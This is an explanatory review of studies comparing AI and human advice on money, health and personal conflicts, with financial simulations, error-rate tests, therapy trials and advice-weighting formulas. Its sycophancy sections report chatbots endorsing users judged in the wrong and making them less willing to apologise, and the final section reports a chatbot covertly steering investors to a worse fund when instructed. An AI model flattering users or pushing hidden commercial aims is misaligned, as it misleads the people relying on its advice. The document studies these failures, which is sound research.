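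Part of the problem was that respondents' questions gave little detail. They described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. When the researchers wrote a detailed prompt that listed the person's finances and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser, its advice on spending after a job loss and in retirement improved, but its advice on rebalancing did not. A competent human adviser would ask for the missing figures. The simulation allowed only one message and one reply, so it can't show how often a chatbot would do the same.

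The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. Asking the same question five times also produced different answers, with a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points in the proportion recommended for shares.

We can compare these results with the evidence on human advisers only indirectly, because the clients, countries and years all differ. Many advisers in the Hong Kong audit recommended only individual risky securities, and the Canadian advisers put almost nobody in index funds. GPT-5.2 made neither mistake on this scale, so it probably chooses investments better than the typical adviser in those studies. The simulated people couldn't borrow, so the study doesn't cover advice about a mortgage or an expensive credit card.

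### Does everyone get the same quality of advice?

Choukhmane and colleagues also reran the simulation with messages from one group of respondents at a time. The simulated people had the same pay, job losses and market returns in every run, so any difference in wealth came from what each group wrote and how GPT-5.2 responded.

| Whose messages | Compared with | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
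| Women | Men | 4.1% lower | Less in shares |
| People who got a financial literacy question wrong | People who got them all right | 4.1% lower | Less in shares |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% lower | Less saving |

Men wrote more about shares and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe places to keep cash. To separate the effect of the questions from any bias in the model, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that gave no clue to the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 recommended putting 1.50 percentage points less in diversified shares when a woman's message included "I am a woman" than when a man's message included "I am a man".

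About two-thirds of this gap (0.96 points) came from differences in what women and men asked. The other 0.54 points came from the gender label, as GPT-5.2 gave women more cautious advice even when they asked the same thing. This split describes one year's advice and doesn't necessarily apply to the 4.1% gap in lifetime wealth. Adding a label for race made no clear difference.

The Hong Kong and German studies found that human advisers also treat women and men differently. An LLM's bias may be easier to find and correct, because a researcher can send it the same message thousands of times with one word changed. But most of the gap would remain even if developers removed the bias, because someone who asks only about savings accounts will hear mostly about savings accounts unless the chatbot brings up the alternatives.

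### How closely does the advice fit the client?

Financial advice can be good on average but ignore the individual client's circumstances. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested for this with 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4) built each client a portfolio from the same 20 investment products. The researchers then trained simpler statistical models to predict the portfolios and used them to measure how much each characteristic had mattered.

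In most of the models, clients' stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. The models recommended shares to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative. Age and the length of the investment mattered much less, and income hardly mattered. The full-sized GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

Ross and Lo summarise this with a concentration score, which is the sum of the squared weights. If five facts about a client each carried 20% of the weight, the score would be 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If one fact carried 88% and four others 3% each, it would be 0.88² + 4 × 0.03² ≈ 0.78. GPT-4o's score for shares was 0.78, so it relied mostly on one fact, although it had a full profile.

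Letting the models search the web made portfolios more diversified. It also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients, apparently because the models drew on the same current products.

It isn't obvious how much weight risk tolerance should carry, although it is one of the main things that should determine how much someone holds in shares. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client, but they argue that advice can't be suitable if it depends almost entirely on risk tolerance. For example, someone who enjoys risk but needs the money for a house deposit next year shouldn't have it all in shares.

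Relying on stated risk tolerance matters more because people's answers change. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same households about risk in 2007 and 2009. The question offered four answers, from taking substantial risks to taking none, and 41% of households chose a different one the second time. The researchers gave seven LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two versions of the profiles of 800 of these households, changing only the answer about risk.

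Across all 800 households, the recommended proportion in shares differed between the two versions by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Where the answer changed, the average difference was 24 to 35 points. Asking the same question twice changed the recommendation by at most 4.2 points. The difference between versions averaged 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 or over, partly because the models limited how much older clients held in shares regardless of what they said about risk.

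Some movement is right, since a person who has really become bolder should get bolder advice. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much movement an unreliable answer can justify with the formula

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

where ρ is the correlation between people's two answers and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, income and the other facts already predict. In the survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.26 / 0.79, or about a third. An adviser should therefore treat a client whose answer rises by one level as only about a third of a level bolder. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much.

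That multiple depends on strong assumptions. The formula treats every changed answer as noise, but the 2008 financial crisis happened between the two interviews and must have made some people more cautious. If the answers were much more reliable than they appear, with a ρ of 0.8, six of the models would still overreact, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 might not overreact at all. The estimate also relies on how each model behaved when told that the answer was very reliable, and the model might treat a perfect measure differently. The swings themselves don't depend on these assumptions, and they were just as large in a separate set of people who answered twice within six months, with no crisis in between.

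Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that human advisers would do better than LLMs, and they ran no human comparison. They do cite a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which an LLM's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did. This suggests that one changed answer would move a human's recommendation less. But other research they cite found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. An adviser who recommends nearly the same thing to everyone is very consistent but will fail many clients. LLMs seem to follow one answer too closely and human advisers seem to adjust too little, but the evidence doesn't settle which error does more harm.

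Telling the models that clients' answers about risk are unreliable reduced the swings in most models' advice, but it also overrode clients who were sincerely cautious. Clients who had said they would take no risk were told to put an average of 22% in shares, up from 4% without the warning.

Asking the client worked much better. Bakshi and colleagues scripted a conversation in which a client picks the wrong answer, the adviser asks about the change, and the client corrects it. The average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed that the change was deliberate, the advice still followed it in full. Because the researchers supplied both the question and a perfectly clear reply, the test showed that the models can use a clarification but didn't test whether they would ask for one.

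### A 57% error rate with no human score

Other financial questions have answers that anyone can check, such as how much a person can pay into a pension before owing extra tax. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports that 18 AI models, tested on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings, gave wrong or incomplete answers 57% of the time. Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the public can't rely on ordinary chatbots.

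The questions ranged from general financial knowledge to problems that combined several tax rules and required exact figures. The models answered each question five times, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) gives the results in more detail but leaves out one retired model.

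| Group | Wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hardest questions | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best model | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 on the hardest questions | 67% |

A model can get most of the details right and still fail most of the test, because an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If a question requires ten such items and a model gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 20 items and 90% accuracy on each, the pass rate falls to 12%, which happens to be the models' average on the hardest questions.

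About 55% of the failures were omissions or other kinds of incompleteness rather than false statements. If that proportion holds across the 17 current models, about a quarter of all their answers failed for some other reason. Invented rules caused 6.1% of failures, or about one answer in 29.

Some of these errors could be expensive. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, describes a pension tax mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have cost someone £17,500. In another case, a model's answer included a made-up rule that people who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. Leaving out a deadline can be just as costly.

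No human adviser appears to have taken the test, since Saturn's summary and the press reports mention only AI models. The 57% figure therefore can't show that chatbots are worse than advisers. An adviser answering from memory might also miss a required warning, but in practice advisers can look up the rules and check a recommendation before sending it. A fair comparison would let them do so, and the marker wouldn't know who wrote each answer.

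The 57% is also not comparable with the 17% of British pension-transfer advice that the regulator found unsuitable. The regulator's reviewers asked whether a recommendation suited the client, whereas Saturn's markers could fail a sound recommendation for leaving out a limit.

Even without a human score, an error rate is useful for ranking models, and here it shows that people who use free versions get worse answers. It can also show whether advice meets an absolute standard, such as being reliable enough for someone to act on a tax answer without checking it. Every model in the test failed that standard. Tests like this date quickly, since newer models generally did better than older ones, and by October Bakshi and colleagues were already testing later models.

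Some AI advice can be judged without a human baseline, because it would be wrong even if some advisers made the same mistake. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes how Which?, the British consumer group, asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the actual allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT didn't notice the error and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules.

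### The studies side by side

Only the King's College London and Zurich studies compare LLMs with professionals on the same cases. Both gave the LLM a written description of each client, so neither tests whether the LLM would have discovered a debt or illness that the client hadn't mentioned. None of the studies tracked real clients' financial outcomes.

| Study | AI models | Baseline | Measure | Result |
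|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | Nine LLMs | 190 private-bank advisers | Estimated value of £100,000 after 20 years | Most cautious AI: £189,100. Advisers: £230,700 before fees, £190,300 after a 1% fee |
| University of Zurich | ChatGPT-4 and Bard | Bankers at one Swiss bank | Risk scores for ten clients | No significant difference for about half the clients |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Mainly GPT-5.2 | People's present behaviour and life-cycle theory | Simulated saving, spending and investing | More saving and wider share ownership than at present, but poor smoothing of spending and little rebalancing |
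| Ross and Lo | Four GPT models | No human baseline | Weight given to each fact about the client | Stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% in most models |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Seven LLMs | The same client with a different answer about risk | Change in the recommended proportion of shares | 10 to 16 percentage points on average |
| Saturn | 17 current models | A fixed marking scheme, with no human score | Wrong or incomplete answers | 57% |

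## How does AI advice on personal problems compare with human advice?

Researchers can't look up the right answer to a personal problem, such as whether a woman should apologise to her sister after a row over their mother's care. When they study advice on relationships, family, work or distress, they therefore rely on substitutes, such as which answer raters prefer. In blind comparisons, raters have usually preferred chatbots' answers to those of newspaper columnists. But people also prefer advice that takes their side, so a high rating doesn't show that the advice is good.

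Ratings are the cheapest substitute. They show whether an answer seems clear and kind, but the rater has heard only one side of the argument and may reward flattery. Researchers can also check advice against the views of experts or a crowd, although experts disagree about hard cases and can share a mistake. Another option is to measure how people feel weeks later. This comes closest to measuring benefit, but it requires a control group, because many people recover from a bad month without any advice. It can also miss harm to others. The woman may feel better because she has stopped speaking to her sister, but the study wouldn't record how the sister feels.

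### How well do therapists and doctors predict?

Researchers can score some of the predictions professionals make about people's lives, such as whether a client will finish therapy worse off than they started. An estimated 5% to 10% of clients do, and a therapist who predicts this can change the treatment.

In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan, Lambert and colleagues compared therapists' predictions with those of a statistical method. For three weeks, 40 therapists predicted after each session whether the client would end up worse. Half were trainees, and the other half had an average of ten years' experience. All of them knew about the comparison, and the researchers reminded them that about 8% of clients would probably get worse.

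Lambert (2015), in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, gives the results. Of 550 clients, 40 got worse. The therapists predicted this for only three clients and were right about one, and that correct prediction came from a trainee. The statistical method identified 36 of the 40. (The abstract of the original paper gives slightly different figures: 85% within three sessions and all of them by the end of therapy.)

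Simple accuracy makes the therapists' predictions look better than they were. They missed 39 clients who got worse and raised two false alarms, so they were right about 509 of the 550, or 92.5%. Someone who predicted that no client would get worse would have been right about 510.

The comparison favoured the statistical method because clients counted as "worse" if they scored worse on a questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and work, and the method used their earlier scores, which the therapists couldn't see. Lambert is also a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire. A method can catch nearly everyone who gets worse if it flags enough clients. In six other studies, only about 20% of the clients this method flagged got worse under ordinary treatment, although most of the rest of those flagged didn't improve either.

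The alarms were still useful. When therapists received them along with tools for working out what had gone wrong, only 5.5% of flagged clients got worse, and the share with a good outcome rose from 22% to 56%. Therapists may not think they need the help. In a survey Lambert cites, 90% placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession and none thought they were below average.

Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, found a similar weakness by reading therapists' notes at an American university counselling centre. They picked 70 sessions at which a client's questionnaire score was clearly worse than at the start of therapy. Only 21% of the notes mentioned any worsening. In another 41 cases, the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, more than twice the 14 points that count as a real change, and 32% of those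 notes mentioned it. These figures probably understate what therapists noticed, since they may not have written everything down.

Doctors have a similar record when they predict how long a dying patient will live, a prediction that affects how families spend the time left. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, collected estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients entering hospice care in Chicago. 20% of the estimates were accurate to within about a third, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic.

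Christakis and Lamont also report that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. This figure is an average of the ratios of predicted to actual survival, so patients who died very soon have a large effect on it. If a doctor predicts 60 days and the patient dies after three, the ratio is 20. Half of these patients died within 24 days. Doctors who had known a patient longer made more errors, and Christakis and Lamont suggest getting a second opinion from a colleague who is less personally invested.

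A larger British study, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), supports part of this result. It followed 1,833 people with incurable cancer. When doctors chose one of ten time bands, most a week or two wide, they were right 32% of the time. A doctor and nurse together chose correctly between "days", "weeks" and "months" 62% of the time, and about 72% of their mistakes were too optimistic.

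The same doctors did much better when they could give probabilities. On average they gave patients a 58% chance of surviving 30 days, and 60% survived. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.169, which is 29% better than the 0.239 they would have scored by giving every patient the overall survival rate, so they could also tell which patients were more likely to survive. Stone and colleagues report a 72% improvement, apparently because they divided by the survival rate instead of by 0.239.

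Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, also found that cancer specialists were well calibrated when they gave a worst, typical and best case for each patient. Doctors' predictions therefore look poor when they must name a date but fairly good when they can express their uncertainty. A fair comparison with AI would have to ask both the question in the same form.

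### Chatbots against columnists

Newspaper advice columns are convenient for comparing AI with people, because each question comes with a published human answer. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Howe, Fay and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model now long outdated, 50 questions from ten columns, including *Dear Abby* and *Miss Manners*. In an online survey, 404 people each read one question and both answers without knowing who had written which. They judged GPT-4's answers more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

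GPT-4's answers were about twice as long as the columnists', so Howe and colleagues ran a second survey of 401 people with answers of equal length. Most people again thought GPT-4's answers were better. The paper shows the percentages only in a chart, but its test statistics imply that about 73% thought GPT-4's answer was better and about 69% thought it was more empathetic. People could not tell which answer came from a computer. Even so, 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would rather have a human answer a question of their own.

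Advice columnists are an odd baseline for personal advice because they write partly to entertain other readers, have limited space and can't ask the letter writer questions. A chatbot's advice could be better than a columnist's and still be worse than that of a counsellor who spends an hour with a client.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues reported that American raters judged advice from GPT-4o, an older model, slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. "Correct" here can only mean that the raters agreed with the advice.

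In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians rated answers by GPT-4 and by experts who wrote for a Swedish newspaper column. They rated GPT-4's answers as at least comparable to the experts' in scientific quality and empathy. The clinicians could not tell which answers were GPT-4's, but they gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) found a similar bias among the public, who rated ChatGPT's advice above their own only if they didn't know that ChatGPT had written it. Ratings of labelled advice therefore partly measure what people think of AI.

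Professionals and the public don't always agree on which advice is more helpful. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the public found ChatGPT's answers about sleep problems both more empathetic and more helpful than those of sleep specialists. Professionals agreed about the empathy but found the specialists' answers more helpful. Most people can judge an answer's tone, but they may not notice when its recommendation is wrong.

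### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Columnists may also score lower because they are more willing to tell people they are in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They measured how often the models and people endorse what an advice seeker has done or plans to do. Some of their questions came from the columns that Howe and colleagues had used.

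| What the user wrote | Human answers endorsing the user | AI answers endorsing the user |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community judged the writer to be in the wrong | 0%, by design | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | No human comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, so it understates the relative difference. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

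This first comparison is also the fairest. For the Reddit posts, the human rate of siding with the writer is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose top-voted reply blamed the writer. Other people would have sided with some of those writers, although Cheng and colleagues found that AI still sided with writers more often than people did when they used online workers' judgements instead.

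The percentages also leave out many answers. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), another AI model sorted the answers, and the main figures count only those that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. For general requests, this typically left 885 of 3,027 answers. For the Reddit posts, the models had to give only a verdict, so they could not give the mixed reply they might give in an ordinary chat. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so newer models may behave differently.

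The human answers came from columnists and from popular Reddit comments, whose writers had no friendship to protect. A close friend might take the woman's side against her sister as readily as a chatbot would.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how this affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply.

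After the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeing version felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the imagined conflicts, willingness was 21% to 28% lower. Participants in those conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 50% of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

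Every participant got either agreement or criticism, so these results don't show that an agreeing chatbot makes people less willing to apologise than no advice would. Some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more apologetic. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had really been at fault. If the sister had behaved badly, telling the woman she was in the wrong would have been the worse advice. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because the Reddit community had already judged that the person should have acted differently. All three experiments ended before anyone could see whether the participants made up with the other person.

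### Why users can rate worse advice higher

Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, trusted them more, and said they were more likely to come back. In the imagined conflicts, participants therefore preferred the advice that the crowd would have called wrong.

The preference is easy to understand. Suppose one chatbot tells the woman that she did nothing wrong, and another asks her how the row looked to her sister. She knows at once which reply feels better, and she has little else to base a rating on because she may never find out whether an apology would have ended the quarrel. A developer who compares the chatbots by their ratings will keep the first one. If the developer also trains the next model on the ratings, that model will learn to agree even more.

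Users may not realise that they are hearing their own view repeated. Agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, yet participants often called them "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, people who were told that a reply came from a human rated it more highly than those told it came from AI, but the label made no clear difference to how much an agreeing reply changed their judgement.

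This problem applies less directly to the surveys of advice columns, because the raters were reading about someone else's life. GPT-4's answers may really have been more complete and more considerate. But if a company reports that its users rate its chatbot above a human adviser, the users may be rewarding the behaviour that makes the advice worse.

### What did the control group get?

Flattery is less likely to skew the results of clinical trials because they measure symptoms rather than whether people liked the advice. Patients still report most of those symptoms themselves, but they answer questions about things like mood and sleep. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College.

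In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use the chatbot Therabot (106 people) or to join a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Users also said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional.

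The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so it showed that using Therabot was better than waiting, but not that it was as good as human therapy. The 51% also overstates Therabot's effect, because some people get better while they wait. Lambert estimates that in typical trials of human therapy, about 65% of treated patients have a good outcome, compared with 35% of those on a waiting list, so more than half of the treated patients who did well would probably have done so anyway.

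Cohen's *d* measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Lambert puts human therapy at about 0.6 against a waiting list, but comparisons between two active treatments usually give only 0 to 0.2. A chatbot could therefore clearly beat a waiting list and still be somewhat worse than a therapist. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial needs about 45 people in each group if *d* is 0.6 and about 390 if it is 0.2, which is far more than the Therabot trial had.

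Other trials have used harder baselines than a waiting list. An early one gave some students Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, and gave others information about mental health. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports a *d* of about 0.44 in Woebot's favour for depression after two weeks, but no significant difference for anxiety.

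Someone who can't get a therapist today may turn to an ordinary chatbot, so ordinary chatbots are a useful baseline too. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. This design can separate the value of a specialised chatbot from the value of talking to any chatbot. But with about 60 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

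*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) pools trials of chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression relative to control groups (*d* = 0.40). At the end of treatment, the average user had milder symptoms than about 66% of the control group. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants found almost no difference (*d* = 0.03). Therabot's apparent success with anxiety is therefore unusual, and another trial would have to repeat it before anyone could rely on it.

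Researchers comparing a chatbot with therapists in a trial would also have to decide how much contact each group gets. The Mental Elf, a blog that reviews mental health research, reports that Therabot's developers credit some of its success to unlimited access. If a chatbot available all day got the same results as a therapist who sees each client for an hour a week, its advice might still be less effective per hour of contact, but the client would benefit from the extra access.

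An average improvement can also hide the people who get worse, and human therapists are poor at spotting them. If 5% to 10% of the 106 people assigned to Therabot had got worse, that would be only five to eleven people, too few for a useful comparison with therapists. Rarer harms are even harder to detect. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a hundred, there would be about a one-in-three chance that a group of 106 included no such case.

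## Does better advice lead to better decisions?

Advice can improve a decision only if the person understands it and gives it the right weight. How accurate a chatbot needs to be depends partly on how much its users rely on it, because users who always follow a poor chatbot adopt all its mistakes, while those who ignore an excellent one gain nothing. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people use human advice, and researchers have now run similar experiments and larger trials with LLMs.

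### How far people move towards advice

The standard method is the judge-adviser experiment. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. A typical question is how many calories an orange contains. Suppose the judge first says 50, the adviser says 90, and the judge's final answer is 62. The judge has moved 12 calories out of a possible 40, so the weight on advice is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the adviser, and 1 means adopting the adviser's answer.

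People in these experiments commonly give advice a weight of around 0.3, which is usually too low. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this underweighting egocentric discounting, and Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, again found that people favoured their own opinion. Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review described egocentric discounting as one of the field's most reliable findings. If two people are equally good at a task, each should normally give the other's estimate half the weight, because one person's overestimate will partly cancel the other's underestimate. But *Seeking advice* reports that people average the two estimates only some of the time. They lose even more accuracy when they have several advisers because, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) note, they give a group of advisers about the same total weight whether it has two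 members or eight.

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Another, from the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, is that caution is a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where advisers may want to mislead. For example, a client whose adviser earns commission has good reason to be cautious. A chatbot can reduce the first problem by explaining its reasons at length whenever someone asks.

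### Do people trust machines more or less than people?

Research on older algorithms seems mixed on how willing people are to rely on them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that members of the public gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

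The two results are compatible because the people who turned against the algorithm had seen it make mistakes. Many chatbot users haven't seen the chatbot make mistakes, at least on the question that matters to them. A steelworker who asks about a pension transfer may not find out for 20 years whether the answer was wrong.

People often prefer LLMs. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites an experiment by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. But style can also affect which advice people prefer. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 Americans the same financial recommendations written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community. Readers ranked the planner's style highest even when the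 recommendations had no author label. A chatbot could adopt that style without giving better advice.

Trusting an adviser more doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the question with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

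ChatGPT seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked it directly how much to give, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the user wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. This experiment is a fairer test of sycophancy than Cheng and colleagues' comparison with columnists and Reddit users, because both kinds of adviser had live conversations with similar people. But the question had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone received good advice.

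Reliance may also change as people get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an LLM about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the LLM seemed much more than its knowledge of personal details did, and an experiment with one conversation can't measure the effect of repeated use.

### How accurate must an adviser be?

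For numerical estimates, we can work out how good an adviser must be at any level of reliance. Let *U* be the user's typical error, *A* the adviser's typical error and *w* the weight on advice. "Typical error" here means the square root of the average squared error. If the two sets of errors are independent and don't lean in the same direction, the average squared error of the final answer is

(1 − *w*)²*U*² + *w*²*A*²

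Suppose the user's typical error is 10 and the adviser's is 20. If the user gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the average squared error is 0.49 × 100 + 0.09 × 400 = 85, so the user's typical error falls from 10 to about 9.2, even though the adviser is only half as accurate. If the user adopts the advice outright (a weight of 1), the typical error rises to 20.

The advice helps as long as *A* is less than *U* × √((2 − *w*)/*w*), where *A* is the adviser's typical error, *U* is the user's, and *w* is the weight the user gives the advice. At a weight of 0.3, a user with a typical error of 10 can benefit from any adviser with a typical error below about 24. If the same user adopts the advice completely, it helps only when the adviser's typical error is below 10.

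The user's and the chatbot's errors are often correlated, for example because both have relied on the same misleading article. If the correlation is *ρ*, the formula gains a third term, 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρUA*. The table shows the largest typical error an adviser can have without making this user's estimates worse.

| Weight on advice | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
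| 0.3 | 23.8 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.0 | 11.1 |
| 0.7 | 13.6 | 11.7 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

An adviser therefore needs to be more accurate the more a user relies on it. Cautious users need a still more accurate adviser if it tends to share their errors, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If the adviser's error is always the same multiple of the user's error, in the same direction, the adviser must be more accurate than the user however much weight the user gives its advice. Sycophancy brings a chatbot closer to this case because the chatbot adopts the user's mistakes along with their views.

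When an adviser is good, users who give its advice little weight benefit less than they could. If the user's typical error is 10, the adviser's is 5, and the errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, which reduces the user's typical error to 4.5. A weight of 0.3 reduces it only to 7.2, about half the possible improvement.

A forecasting experiment shows that even a flawed assistant can help. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people could consult an LLM while they answered six forecasting questions. One group had an assistant designed to forecast like a superforecaster, and another had one designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model. Both of the stronger assistants improved people's accuracy.

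The overconfident assistant could have helped because users relied on it only partly and its errors differed from theirs. Discussing the question may also have made people think harder. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment didn't isolate the reason. Schoenegger and colleagues also warn that outliers affected the results, so the pattern needs further testing.

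### Good and bad advice about two funds

People can't always compromise between their own view and an adviser's. A worker either transfers a pension or keeps it, so following bad advice means making the wrong choice. Greubel and colleagues tested a decision of this kind by having people choose between two imaginary index funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

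Which fund was better depended on how much the person had already decided to invest in each period. Someone investing 45 units would keep the equivalent of (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 in the first fund and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 in the second, before market returns. With 100 units, the second fund was better, by 91.2 to 89.2. Both funds had the same returns before fees, so market performance didn't affect which one was better. Participants earned real money from their choices.

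The researchers randomly instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, without telling the investors. Human advisers in other groups received a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose a particular fund. The table shows how often investors chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7% did.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund | How often the adviser must be right to help |
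|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 55% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 52% |
| Member of the public | 80.1% | 48.8% | 48% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 58% |

The last column shows how often an adviser must recommend the better fund for investors to do as well as they did without help. If the neutral chatbot recommended the better fund in a fraction *q* of cases, 87.2*q* + 34.4(1 − *q*) per cent of investors would choose correctly. This equals the 63.7 per cent who chose correctly without help when *q* is about 0.55. The calculation assumes that an honest mistake is as persuasive as a deliberate push toward the worse fund. The lay advisers could be wrong slightly more often than the chatbots and still do no harm overall, because investors followed them less.

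When asked neutrally which fund was better, GPT-5 mini was right in 99% of 1,000 trials. The damage came from the instruction to promote the worse fund, so a test of the model's financial knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

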